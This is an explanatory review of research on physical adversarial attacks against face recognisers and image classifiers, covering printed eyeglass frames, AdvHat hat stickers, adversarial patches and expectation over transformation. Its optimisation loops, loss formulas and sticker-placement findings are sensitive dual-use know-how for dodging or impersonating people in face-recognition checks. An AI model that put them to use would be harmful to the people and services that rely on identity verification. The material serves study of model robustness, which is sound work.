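# Physical adversarial attacks on face classifiers using hats, printed patches and 3D-printed objects

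## How does a face recogniser decide who someone is, and how can a worn object fool it?

A face recogniser is a computer system that decides whose face a picture shows. Phones and banking apps use face recognisers to check a customer's identity, employers use them to control doors, and surveillance systems use them to pick people out of camera footage. A physical adversarial attack uses an object, worn or stuck to the face, whose pattern or shape the attacker has computed to make the system give a wrong answer. Unlike an ordinary disguise, the object can leave most of the face visible.

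The best-known early attack, from 2016, used eyeglass frames with a printed front. Researchers have since tried stickers on hats, patches on the face, printed masks and 3D-printed shapes. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 40 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Researchers often use the term "face classifiers" loosely for two different kinds of system, and a result on one does not necessarily hold for the other.

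### From the camera to a name

A face recogniser first has to find the face in a picture, using a program called a detector. If the detector misses a face, the system never tries to identify it. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the eyeglass frames, tested whether faces could be hidden from a detector in a side experiment on 20 photographs of public figures. Altering the pixels of the face made the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular one, miss 19 of the 20 faces. When the researchers added accessories such as a blond wig and a winter hat before altering the pixels, the detector missed all 20, and the alterations were much smaller. They added the accessories only in image files and did not test real ones.

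Next, software shifts, turns and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth land on roughly the same spots, and shrinks the result to a small picture of standard size. The networks in the 2016 paper take 224 by 224 pixels. ArcFace, a publicly available model that several later attacks target, takes 112 by 112, or 12,544 pixels in total. Hair, the front of a hat, the rims of a pair of glasses and anything else inside the crop go in with the face. Unless the operator adds a check, the later steps don't separate skin from printed paper.

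A neural network then turns the small picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has 4,096 entries in the network used in the eyeglass experiments and 512 in *ArcFace*, by Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019). Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart. Nobody assigns an entry to a particular feature, such as the width of the nose.

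To compare two embeddings, a system can measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when both lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If both lists have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine is just the sum of products. Finally, the system treats two faces as the same person if their similarity is above a decision threshold set by the operator.

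### Fixed lists and open systems

Some recognisers choose from a fixed list of people instead of ending with that comparison. Such a classifier uses the features of the face to give each person on the list a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. It gives a stranger one of the listed names too, because it has no output for "somebody else". Sharif and colleagues attacked three of these classifiers in 2016, with 10, 143 and 2,622 people on their lists.

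An operator can reduce wrong identifications by requiring a minimum probability before accepting a match, but this also rejects some correct ones. For the ten-person network, a minimum of 0.85 let no wrong identifications through and still accepted 92.31% of the right ones. The 143-person network did about as well at 0.90, with a false acceptance rate of 0.4%. Reducing that rate to zero would have cut correct acceptances to 41.42%, which the researchers considered unusable.

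An open system stores an embedding for each enrolled person, instead of having a fixed list of people in its network, and compares every new face with the stored embeddings. Many of the faces that pass the camera may belong to people who aren't enrolled, so the best match counts only if it clears a threshold, as Komkov and Petiushko explain in *AdvHat* (2019), a study of a sticker worn on a hat. Their threshold applies to a cosine and the 0.85 above applies to a probability, so the two numbers are not comparable.

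### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In a dodging attack the wearer wants not to be recognised, while in an impersonation attack they want the system to take them for a chosen other person. If the system always picks a name from a fixed list, a successful dodge makes it pick someone else's, which may get an uninvolved person into trouble. In an open system, the wearer's similarity to their own record only has to fall below the threshold, and the result can be no match. Impersonation is generally harder because the wearer has to match one particular record, rather than just differ enough from their own.

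A white-box attacker has the network's weights. With those, the attacker can work out for each pixel of the object which change of colour would push the output in the wanted direction, make a small change, and repeat. Wang and colleagues write the attacked picture as

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the photograph, p is the pattern on the object, and M is a stencil with the value 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 everywhere else. Only p changes. Against an open system, a dodger changes p to lower the cosine between the embedding of x_adv and the dodger's own record, and an impersonator changes it to raise the cosine with the target's record. Against a fixed list, the same procedure lowers the probability of the wearer's own name or raises that of the target.

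The stencil matters because changes too faint to notice do not survive printing. When Sharif and colleagues altered the whole face in the image file, the attack succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 colour steps per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern added an average error of 22.9. A physical attack therefore needs bold colours in a confined area, and an accessory is a natural place for them.

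A black-box attacker, who lacks the model's weights, can send pictures to the system and learn from its answers. In the 2016 paper, researchers did this with Face++, a commercial service they had set up to recognise ten people. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, though again only with glasses drawn into image files. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the object on a model they have and hopes that it also works on the target. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognisers, found that for black-box attacks, knowing the target's network design accurately matters much more than knowing its training data.

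An attack can transfer more often from one network to another than in the reverse direction. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the successor to the eyeglass paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) took video frames in which a wearer had dodged one network and ran them through another. Frames that fooled the larger network, VGG, also fooled the compact OpenFace 44 to 52% of the time, while frames that fooled OpenFace also fooled VGG 20 to 28% of the time.

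Most of these objects are person-specific, since the attacker computes the pattern from photographs of the person who will wear it. A universal attack works for people whose photographs weren't used to make it. The 2019 paper computed patterns from photographs of 100 of the 143 people on a list and selected ten pairs of glasses. For 92 to 94% of the remaining people, at least one of the ten pairs was enough to dodge recognition. This test also used image files, because a physical version would have needed more volunteers than the team could manage.

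### Reading a similarity against a threshold

A small example shows how much depends on the threshold. Take embeddings with three entries instead of 512, all of length 1 up to rounding:

- the person's stored record: (0.60, 0.80, 0.00)
- a new picture, bare-headed: (0.50, 0.50, 0.71)
- a new picture with the object on: (0.25, 0.00, 0.97)

The bare-headed similarity is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.00 × 0.71 = 0.70. With the object, it is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.15. The angle between the face's vector and the record grows from about 46 degrees to about 81, so the two are nearly unrelated.

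Whether the attack worked depends on the similarity threshold the system uses to recognise someone. Komkov and Petiushko give a range of thresholds for ArcFace, taken from a standard identification test, from 0.328, where the system wrongly accepts one face in ten, to 0.823, where it wrongly accepts one in a thousand. At 0.328, the attack worked, because the object lowered the similarity from 0.70, which is above the threshold, to 0.15, which is below it. At 0.823, the object changed no decision, because the system already failed to recognise the person at 0.70. Anyone who counted "not recognised with the object on" as a success would wrongly count this second case as one.

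This is why *AdvHat* reports similarities rather than a success rate, as do Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*. They tested forehead stickers on ten people against an ArcFace model. The average similarity to the wearer's own record fell from 0.92 to 0.31, which is just low enough to dodge recognition at a threshold of 0.328 and easily low enough at 0.823. A stricter system, which has a higher threshold, is therefore easier to dodge, but it also makes impersonation harder. The average similarity to the impersonation target rose from 0.09 to 0.30, which is a real effect but still too low, on average, to succeed at either threshold.

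### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues printed a computed pattern on glossy paper and fixed it to the front of real eyeglass frames, for about 22 cents a pair. The frames covered about 6% of the standard picture. Three of the researchers wore them and tried to fool two white-box networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The percentages are shares of the photographs taken, and the last column counts only photographs in which the target's probability also exceeded the network's threshold.

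| People on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Taken for the target | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B, woman, 24 | 97.22% | wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C, man, 24 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

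Dodging worked in nearly every case. Impersonation was much less reliable. With the threshold on, two of the six attempts succeeded every time, two never did, and the other two succeeded some of the time. The network's top guess for unaltered photographs was always correct for all three people, so chance does not explain the successes.

In the ten-person test, the normal frames never hid Wearer C, who needed a pair covering 10% of the picture to reach the 80% in the table. He was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses. The researchers suspect that this made the network more likely to identify anyone in glasses as him, which would make it harder for him to hide by wearing them.

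The tests took place under easy conditions. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The paper acknowledges that a street camera would be a harder test.

The 2019 successor addressed part of this by training a second network to draw patterns that resemble real eyeglass designs and also fool the recogniser. It computed the patterns over varied head positions and light levels. The 2016 method penalised patterns that were too jagged or used colours a printer cannot reproduce, while the 2019 network learned from pictures of real eyeglasses whose colours the team had first converted to printable ones. With the wearers turning and nodding, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames, against 67% for the 2016 method in the same test. Impersonation succeeded in about 70%, against 31%, although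 the team sometimes had to try up to four targets before one worked. Under changing light, the new method succeeded in 96% of frames for dodging and 61% for impersonation.

The new method's gain in dodging came mostly from one of the three wearers. Even with the head movement, the 2016 method averaged about 95% success for the other two. For him, it scored zero on three of the four networks and 36% on the fourth. He was the same man whom the ordinary frames had failed to hide in 2016. The improvement is worth having, but he makes up a third of the data, so his results strongly affect the average.

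Komkov and Petiushko later objected that both eyeglass papers fixed the light, the angle of the face and the background. That is fair for the 2016 paper but not for its successor, which varied both light and angle.

The length of the lists is a more serious limit. The physical tests all attacked fixed-list classifiers with at most 143 identities. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with embedding models such as ArcFace, which typically train on millions of pictures of tens of thousands of people. They also claim that the eyeglasses fail against such models, and say *AdvHat* verified this. *AdvHat* reports no test of eyeglasses, so it doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

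The last complaint is that someone has to cut the frames out of the paper along a complicated outline. Komkov and Petiushko wanted an attack that needs only a printed rectangle.

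## How is a printed pattern made to keep working in front of a camera?

A pattern that fools a recogniser as an image file may fail once it is printed and filmed. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs neighbouring dots together, and the wearer moves. Researchers developed the standard remedies in 2016 and 2017, mostly on object classifiers rather than on face recognisers. An object classifier picks a label for a picture, such as "turtle" or "toaster", from a fixed list, much as the simpler face recognisers pick a person. Most of the classifiers below were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

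### Why a faint change gets lost

The usual attack on an image file makes a small change to every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values, three per pixel, and the attacker changes each one in the direction that lowers the classifier's score for the correct answer. Each change matters little alone, but together they are enough to change the output. The attack only works if each change stays in the right place. When a camera shifts or blurs the picture, many changes land where they raise the correct answer's score or blend with opposite changes next to them, so they partly cancel.

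Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, showed with digital images how easily an adversarial change can lose its effect. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool a network, then cropped each one to a region containing the object before running the network. Accuracy returned almost to its level on unaltered pictures. Their explanation is that training teaches a network to recognise an object at different sizes and positions, but the faint change loses much of its effect away from the size and position for which the attacker computed it.

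Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered pictures to fool a classifier called Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light. Software then cut out each picture and straightened it. They changed each colour value by no more than a limit ε, which was at most 16 steps out of 255. People see changes of this size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

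Kurakin and colleagues compared several ways of computing the change. The "fast" method calculates the harmful direction for each colour value once, then moves every value by the full ε. The "least likely class" method takes many small steps towards the category that the network considers least likely, which gives a finer pattern. To measure how often printing and photographing undo the alteration, they defined a destruction rate. It is the share of pictures that the network gets right again after they are printed and photographed, counting only those it got right before the alteration and wrong after it. Each row below is based on about 100 randomly chosen pictures.

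| Method | Limit ε | Altered pictures classified correctly, in the file | Altered pictures classified correctly, in the photograph | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

For comparison, the network correctly classified 71 to 80% of the unaltered pictures after the same printing and photographing. The crude method lost the least effectiveness in this process. The least-likely-class attack was nearly perfect on the digital images but lost most of its effectiveness when they were printed.

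The team also tried selecting only pictures on which the attack had worked with high confidence before printing. With the finer methods, this could make the results worse. At the limit of 16, one of them had a destruction rate of 40.4% on random pictures and 60.0% on the selected ones. The researchers suspect that these methods reach high confidence through very exact adjustments between pixels, which a photograph ruins. High confidence in the digital file is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will work in print.

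Some attacks survived even though the average printing error in the eyeglass study was larger than any change in this experiment. This is probably because part of the error is the same everywhere, such as a general darkening, which does little harm to an attack. In simulated tests, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the fast attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did far more damage, undoing up to 80 to 90% of attacks by the finer methods.

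Kurakin and colleagues pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues varied the distance, photographing altered stop signs printed on A4 paper from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Against the YOLO object detector, the destruction rate of a fine-grained attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres, because the camera could no longer pick up the small details.

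The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to disrupt. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attack. A coarser pattern, made against a traffic-sign classifier, had a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5 metres. A better reading is that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which depends on how fine its detail is.

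None of these attackers took the printer into account when computing the change. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the print test but included the real printer and camera in the computation. At each step they printed the current version, photographed it, ran the network on the photograph and corrected the file. To turn a correction to the photograph into a correction to the file, they treated the printer and camera as if they copied every pixel unchanged. This makes the size of each correction wrong but usually keeps its direction right, because brightening a dot in the file also brightens it in the photograph.

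With a limit of 4 steps, the network still classified three of six printed pictures correctly after a standard multi-step attack. It got none right after the version with the printer in the loop, although that version was the weaker one in the image file. So faint changes can survive if the attacker knows exactly what will happen to them. But the test covered only six pictures on flat sheets, with one printer, one phone and a fresh printout at every step, and somebody walking past a surveillance camera can't control the conditions that closely.

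### A small change everywhere or a large one in a small area

An attacker who cannot control the angle, distance or light can make the change bigger instead. In their own test, Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel, but only slightly. They contrasted this with the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, where the attacker could use any colour but could change only the frames.

In symbols, the faint attack requires

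|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

where x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. An adversarial patch drops this limit inside the stencil. A pixel there can go from black to white, a change of 255 steps, so an ordinary printing error leaves most of it standing.

The drawback is that people can see the pattern. Xu and colleagues complain that such attacks loosen the original definition of an adversarial example, which requires the change to be too small to notice. That is a fair point about terminology, but it matters less for a worn object, because a hat is visible anyway and a bystander has no particular reason to know what the sticker on it is for.

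### Averaging over many views

Bold colours don't help if the pattern only works from straight ahead. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most distances and angles, and expected that doing so would offer "very significant insights" into how networks represent patterns. In the same month, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) presented a general method for building one, called expectation over transformation (EOT). Its best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

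EOT optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, where older attacks optimise it for one picture. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

- x is the original picture and x′ the altered one.
- t is one transformation, for example "rotate by ten degrees and darken slightly", and t(x′) is the picture that the network receives after it.
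- T is the range of transformations from which the attacker draws at random, and E_{t∼T} is the average over those draws.
- y is the answer the attacker wants, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to it.
- d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping that difference small.

For a patch, the attacker can drop the term with d, because the patch is visible anyway. Against a face recogniser that compares embeddings, the attacker can replace log P with the cosine similarity to the target's stored embedding.

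There are endlessly many poses, so nobody can compute the average exactly. The attacker estimates it by sampling, in a loop:

1. Place the current pattern on a photograph.
2. Make several copies and give each a random pose, size and brightness.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. For each copy, compute the gradient, which tells for every pixel of the pattern how the result would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
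5. Average the gradients over the copies and move the pattern a little in the direction of the average.
6. Draw new random views and start again.

If changing a pixel helps in one view but hurts in the others, its gradients mostly cancel, so the pattern keeps the changes that work across views. Step 4 requires software that can trace every pixel of a transformed copy back to the pattern. This is easy for flat pictures because rotating, scaling and darkening only mix and shift pixel values. Using more copies per step gives a better estimate but takes proportionally longer. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers on traffic signs, chose four copies per step.

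Here is an example with invented numbers. Two patterns are meant to make a face recogniser name a chosen target. The table gives the probability the recogniser assigns to that target in each of three poses.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Turned left | Turned right | Average probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | −1.48 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

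An attacker who tests only from the front picks A, while one who uses EOT picks B. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a pattern that fails badly in one pose gets a poor score even if it does well in the others.

The example also shows a weakness of averaging. If the operator accepts a name only at a probability of 0.85 or more, pattern A works in one pose out of three and pattern B in none. A is then the better attack for a wearer who can choose when to face the camera.

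Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each altered to make the classifier report a randomly chosen target category. Across 1,000 random views of each altered picture, the classifier reported the target in 96.4% of views on average and the true category in 0.9%. With the unaltered pictures, it reported the true category in 70.0% of views. The views were simulated and came from the same ranges used in the optimisation, so the 96.4% is weak evidence of how well the method works with real cameras. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method guarantees nothing outside those ranges.

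The attacker chooses those ranges. The ones below come from that 2017 test and from *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of patches against a newer type of image network. Brightness and noise are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| What varies | Athalye and colleagues | *Vision Transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | ±20° |
| Size | 0.9 to 1.4 times | 0.25 to 1.25 times |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | ±0.1 |
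| Contrast | fixed | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Slant (shear) | fixed | up to ±0.7 |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |

The range of rotations has hardly changed in eight years, but the range of sizes is much wider in the newer study, to allow for objects at different distances. Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker generally needs a larger visible change to cover a wider range, and that no pattern works if the range is too wide. The patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) fooled detectors across whole video sequences, which the July paper had doubted was possible, but they too needed large changes.

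Sharif and colleagues had already done a modest version of this for the eyeglass frames, optimising one pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer while randomly shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees. Worn objects need more than shifts and flat rotations because they can bend, as a sticker on a hat does around the head, for instance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) lists creases, missing pieces and smooth bending among the effects that attackers have since added to EOT, and notes that the choice of camera can also make a big difference.

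Testing remains a problem even with better simulation, because a printed patch can't change once it is in place, and a handful of photographs covers only a few of the views a moving camera will get. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore reconstructs a real scene in software and tests one fixed patch in it while varying the viewing conditions step by step.

### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a pattern should not depend on them. Attackers discourage such differences with a penalty called total variation. Sharif and colleagues brought it into this field from earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), which gives the formula as

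TV(p) = Σ_{i,j} √[ (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ]

Here p_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in row i and column j of the pattern. The formula compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right, and adds up the results over the whole pattern. At the edges, a missing neighbour counts as no difference.

Take two invented grids of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

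- smooth: each of the three rows is (0, 0.5, 1)
- chequered: the rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1)

In the smooth grid, nothing changes from one row to the next. There are six steps of 0.5 to the right, so the total variation is 6 × 0.5 = 3. In the chequered grid, four pixels differ by 1 from the pixels to their right and below, and each contributes √2, or about 1.41. Four more, along the right and bottom edges, have only one such neighbour and contribute 1 each. The bottom-right corner contributes nothing. The total is 4√2 + 4 ≈ 9.66, about three times as much, although both grids run from black to white.

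If a camera blurs each column into a single value, the smooth grid keeps its values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The chequered grid becomes 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, losing two thirds of its contrast.

The attacker adds total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, to the main objective with a weight. Minimising total variation alone would leave a plain square with no pattern. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which made patches that hide people from a person detector, combined it with the detector's score and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. Smoothness also helps against defences that clean a picture before the network processes it, since these remove fine noise more easily than coarse shapes.

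The penalty on colours is the non-printability score, which also comes from the eyeglass paper. The attacker prints a sheet of sample colours, photographs it, and lists the colours that appear in the photo. For each pixel of the pattern, the score is the product of the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour on the list. This product is near zero if the pixel's colour is close to any listed colour, and high if it is far from all of them. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

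Such a list works only if the printer makes the same errors every time. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied between the 3D prints they ordered, so they added random colour errors to EOT instead. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches that mislead robot-control models, trains a small network to predict how printing and photographing will shift each colour, and uses it alongside EOT.

### One sticker for any scene

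Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, took the averaging further. They wanted a single sticker that makes an object classifier report "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. Their patch p maximises

E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A(p, x, l, t) is photograph x with the patch pasted in at location l after transformation t. The average now also runs over a collection of photographs X and a range of locations L, so the patch can't rely on any particular background or position.

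The team also averaged over networks, computing one patch on five ImageNet classifiers together and testing it on the same five. For a black-box test, they computed a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. They also made patches for single networks and used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control. Averaging over networks works much like averaging over poses, because the patch can't rely on a quirk of one network if it must also fool the others. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later adopted the method for this reason to build a public test set of ten patches, each applied to 5,000 pictures.

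For every patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random places into 400 random pictures, and they reported the success rates as curves rather than exact figures. The computed patches did far better than the picture of a real toaster, but had to cover a sizeable part of the image to work reliably. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) independently compared Brown's stickers with a pasted picture of the target for ten random target categories, and the stickers again did better.

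*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) gives more exact figures on size. It tested patches from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels against a ResNet classifier. Success rose with every increase in size and was close to 100% from 64 by 64 pixels upwards. A 64 by 64 patch would cover about 8% of a 224 by 224 picture. The study makes its patches by a different method from Brown's, so its figures are only a rough guide to Brown's patches.

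Brown and colleagues printed the patch on a standard colour printer and tested it on a table with a banana and a notebook. Without the patch, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of the table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. However, the paper gives no success rate over a series of printed tests, and VGG16 was one of the five networks the team had used to compute the patch.

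The researchers tested the printed patch on a phone app they had not used to make it, and it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not optimised the colours for printing. They also found that a patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

"Adversarial Patch" argues that an ImageNet classifier, which has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, learns to go by the most conspicuous one, and that the attack works because the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. The paper does not test this directly. If the explanation is right, the success rates may not carry over to faces. A face recogniser gets a crop with one face in it, and a sticker on the forehead has to change the embedding of that face rather than draw attention away from it. The task is easier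 in one respect, because the alignment step puts the forehead in roughly the same place every time, so the attacker has far fewer positions to cover.

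## What did adversarial hats achieve?

*AdvHat*, by Komkov and Petiushko, describes a dodging attack, in which the system should still find the wearer's face but fail to match it to the wearer's record. They printed a coloured rectangle on an ordinary printer and stuck it to the front of a hat. A plain rectangle of paper fits there, and the area is close enough to the face that part of it appears in the image the recogniser compares. Other groups have fitted hats with infrared or ultraviolet lamps, whose light passers-by can't see.

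*AdvHat* is a white-box attack on an ArcFace network, and the attacker computes each sticker for one particular wearer.

### Bending the sticker in software

A flat sticker curves around the head when someone puts it on a hat. It also tilts, because the front of a hat is rarely vertical. If the attacker ignored this, parts of the pattern would appear slightly out of place in the camera image. Komkov and Petiushko therefore simulate both the curve and the tilt before they compute the pattern.

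For the curve, let x run sideways from the middle of the sticker, y upwards and z into the depth. The researchers bend the sticker onto the surface

z = a · x²

This surface is a parabolic cylinder. From above it looks like a parabola, and it has the same shape at every height. The number a sets how strongly it curves.

Paper doesn't stretch, so a point that lay a distance x from the middle of the flat sheet must still lie x from the middle when measured along the curve. Its new sideways position, x′, is therefore smaller than x. A tiny step dx to the side moves the point back by 2a·x·dx, which makes the step along the curve √(1 + 4a²x²) · dx long. Adding up these steps from the middle to x′ gives, for the right half of the sticker,

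x = a · [ x′ · √(x′² + c²) + c² · ln( (x′ + √(x′² + c²)) / c ) ], with c = 1/(2a)

The paper prints this formula with x and x′ swapped. This is probably a notation error, because the printed version would widen the sticker.

For example, if a sticker reaches 1 unit to each side and a = 0.5, its edge moves in from 1.00 to about 0.89 and back by 0.40. A point halfway to the edge moves in only from 0.50 to 0.48. Seen from the front, the inner half of each side is 0.48 units wide and the outer half 0.41, so the pattern looks squeezed towards its edges.

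The tilt is a rotation of the bent sticker in three dimensions, like a nod. The researchers photographed each wearer with a blank white sticker on the hat to estimate realistic values for the curve and tilt. Because these estimates are inexact, they varied both values slightly while computing the pattern, a small-scale use of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over simulated views.

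Next, the software pastes the bent sticker onto a photograph of the wearer, then aligns the picture and shrinks it to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace takes. The order matters because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so some pixels at the edge of a real sticker combine paper with whatever lies next to it. An attacker who pasted the sticker onto an already shrunken face would compute the pattern for unblended edges, which real pictures don't have.

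The photograph of the face is 600 by 600 pixels and the sticker file is 400 by 900. Each has 360,000 pixels, about 29 times as many as ArcFace's input, so most of the sticker's fine detail never reaches the network.

### Computing the pattern

The computation lowers the sum of two quantities:

L = cos(e_x, e_a) + λ · TV(p)

Here e_x is the embedding of the picture with the sticker, e_a is the wearer's own record, computed from a plain photograph, and TV(p) is the total variation of the sticker p, which penalises jagged patterns. The weight λ is only 0.0001, but the penalty can still be large because total variation is summed over the whole sticker. If each of the 360,000 pixels contributes 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty comes to 0.36, comparable to the fall in similarity that the attacker wants. The researchers left out the penalty on unprintable colours because it made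 no difference in their experiments.

In each round, the software averages over a batch of slightly different bends, tilts and positions and moves every colour value by a fixed step, which is 5 out of 255 at first and 1 after progress stalls. To detect a stall, it tests the sticker on the same realistic picture after every round and fits a straight line through the last 100 results. The stage ends when that line no longer slopes downwards.

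The finished stickers reminded the researchers of raised eyebrows.

### Why the hat sits so low

Komkov and Petiushko ran two digital experiments to find the best place for the sticker. In the first, they placed it at various heights above the eyes and found that lower positions gave lower similarities. In the second, they used gradients to optimise the sticker's position as well as its colours, requiring only that it stay above the eyes. In every run, the sticker moved down towards the eyes.

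For the physical tests, the wearers therefore pulled the hat down to their eyes and put the sticker as low as it would go. The experiments don't establish why low positions work better. One possible reason is that a lower sticker probably has more of its area inside the crop. Another is that it lies closer to the eyes and covers the eyebrows.

A hat in this position hides the forehead even without a sticker, so the researchers compared each wearer with the sticker to the same wearer in the plain hat.

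### Ten people in front of a camera

The main test involved ten people, four female (aged 5, 16, 23 and 30) and six male (aged 8, 24, 24, 29, 32 and 36). All photographs showed the full face in even light. The researchers photographed each person without a hat, with the hat, and with a blank sticker on the hat. They then computed and printed that person's sticker and took a fourth photograph.

"AdvHat" reports the wearer's similarity to their own record, both in the plain hat and with the sticker added, and the difference between the two. It also reports the highest similarity to any of 1,000 other people from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs. It gives no success rate because operators set different decision thresholds for different purposes.

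With the sticker on, only one of the ten wearers had a similarity above 0.2 to their own record. The lowest threshold the paper lists for ArcFace is 0.328, so at least nine of the ten would have gone unrecognised at every listed threshold. The published figures do not allow a more precise success rate.

A strict system might have failed to recognise some of these people even in the plain hat. That can hardly explain the result at the loosest threshold, 0.328. The sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten people, so their similarity in the plain hat must have been above 0.328 unless the sticker brought it well below zero.

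The comparison with strangers does not depend on the threshold. In almost every case, the closest of the 1,000 strangers was more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own record. The exception was the person whose similarity to their own record stayed above 0.2, since no stranger reached that value.

The two people whose similarity fell by less than 0.5 were the children aged 5 and 8. Children had lower similarities in the plain hat, so their scores had less room to fall. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that the system could still recognise them with the sticker on.

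The researchers did not report similarity scores for a blank sticker, which would have been a useful control. They photographed everyone with one but used those pictures only to work out the bend and the tilt. The drop in similarity from plain hat to printed sticker therefore combines the effect of the computed pattern with the effect of covering the same area with any piece of paper. Brown and colleagues included such a control when they compared their toaster patch with an ordinary picture of a toaster.

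Some disguises work without starting from an optimised pattern, which raises the question of how much a covering can do by itself. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) started from 120 design ideas and tested 50 of them in the laboratory, where 19 got past face recognition. The team used those 19 to develop seven disguises, which it tested on 14 people.

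### Other poses, lights and networks

Four of the ten people posed again for *AdvHat* in eleven further conditions. Eight of these were head positions, combining leaning forward or back with turning left or right, and three were kinds of lighting. In each condition, the researchers took one photograph with the plain hat and one with the sticker. They reused the stickers from the main test without adapting the patterns to the new conditions.

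The similarities with the sticker were higher than in the main test, but the attack still worked. Komkov and Petiushko believe it works despite head movements as long as the sticker stays visible, but they call the test set "crucially small" and do not draw a firm conclusion.

The similarity stayed below 0.2 when the wearer leaned forward, and it rose gradually as the head came up. Leaning forward turns the front of the hat towards the camera, so the sticker takes up more of the picture. A camera mounted above head height would have much the same view, which would help the attacker, but the researchers didn't test one. They also suggest that a pattern over the whole hat could make a wearer fully unrecognisable to surveillance cameras, but they didn't test this either.

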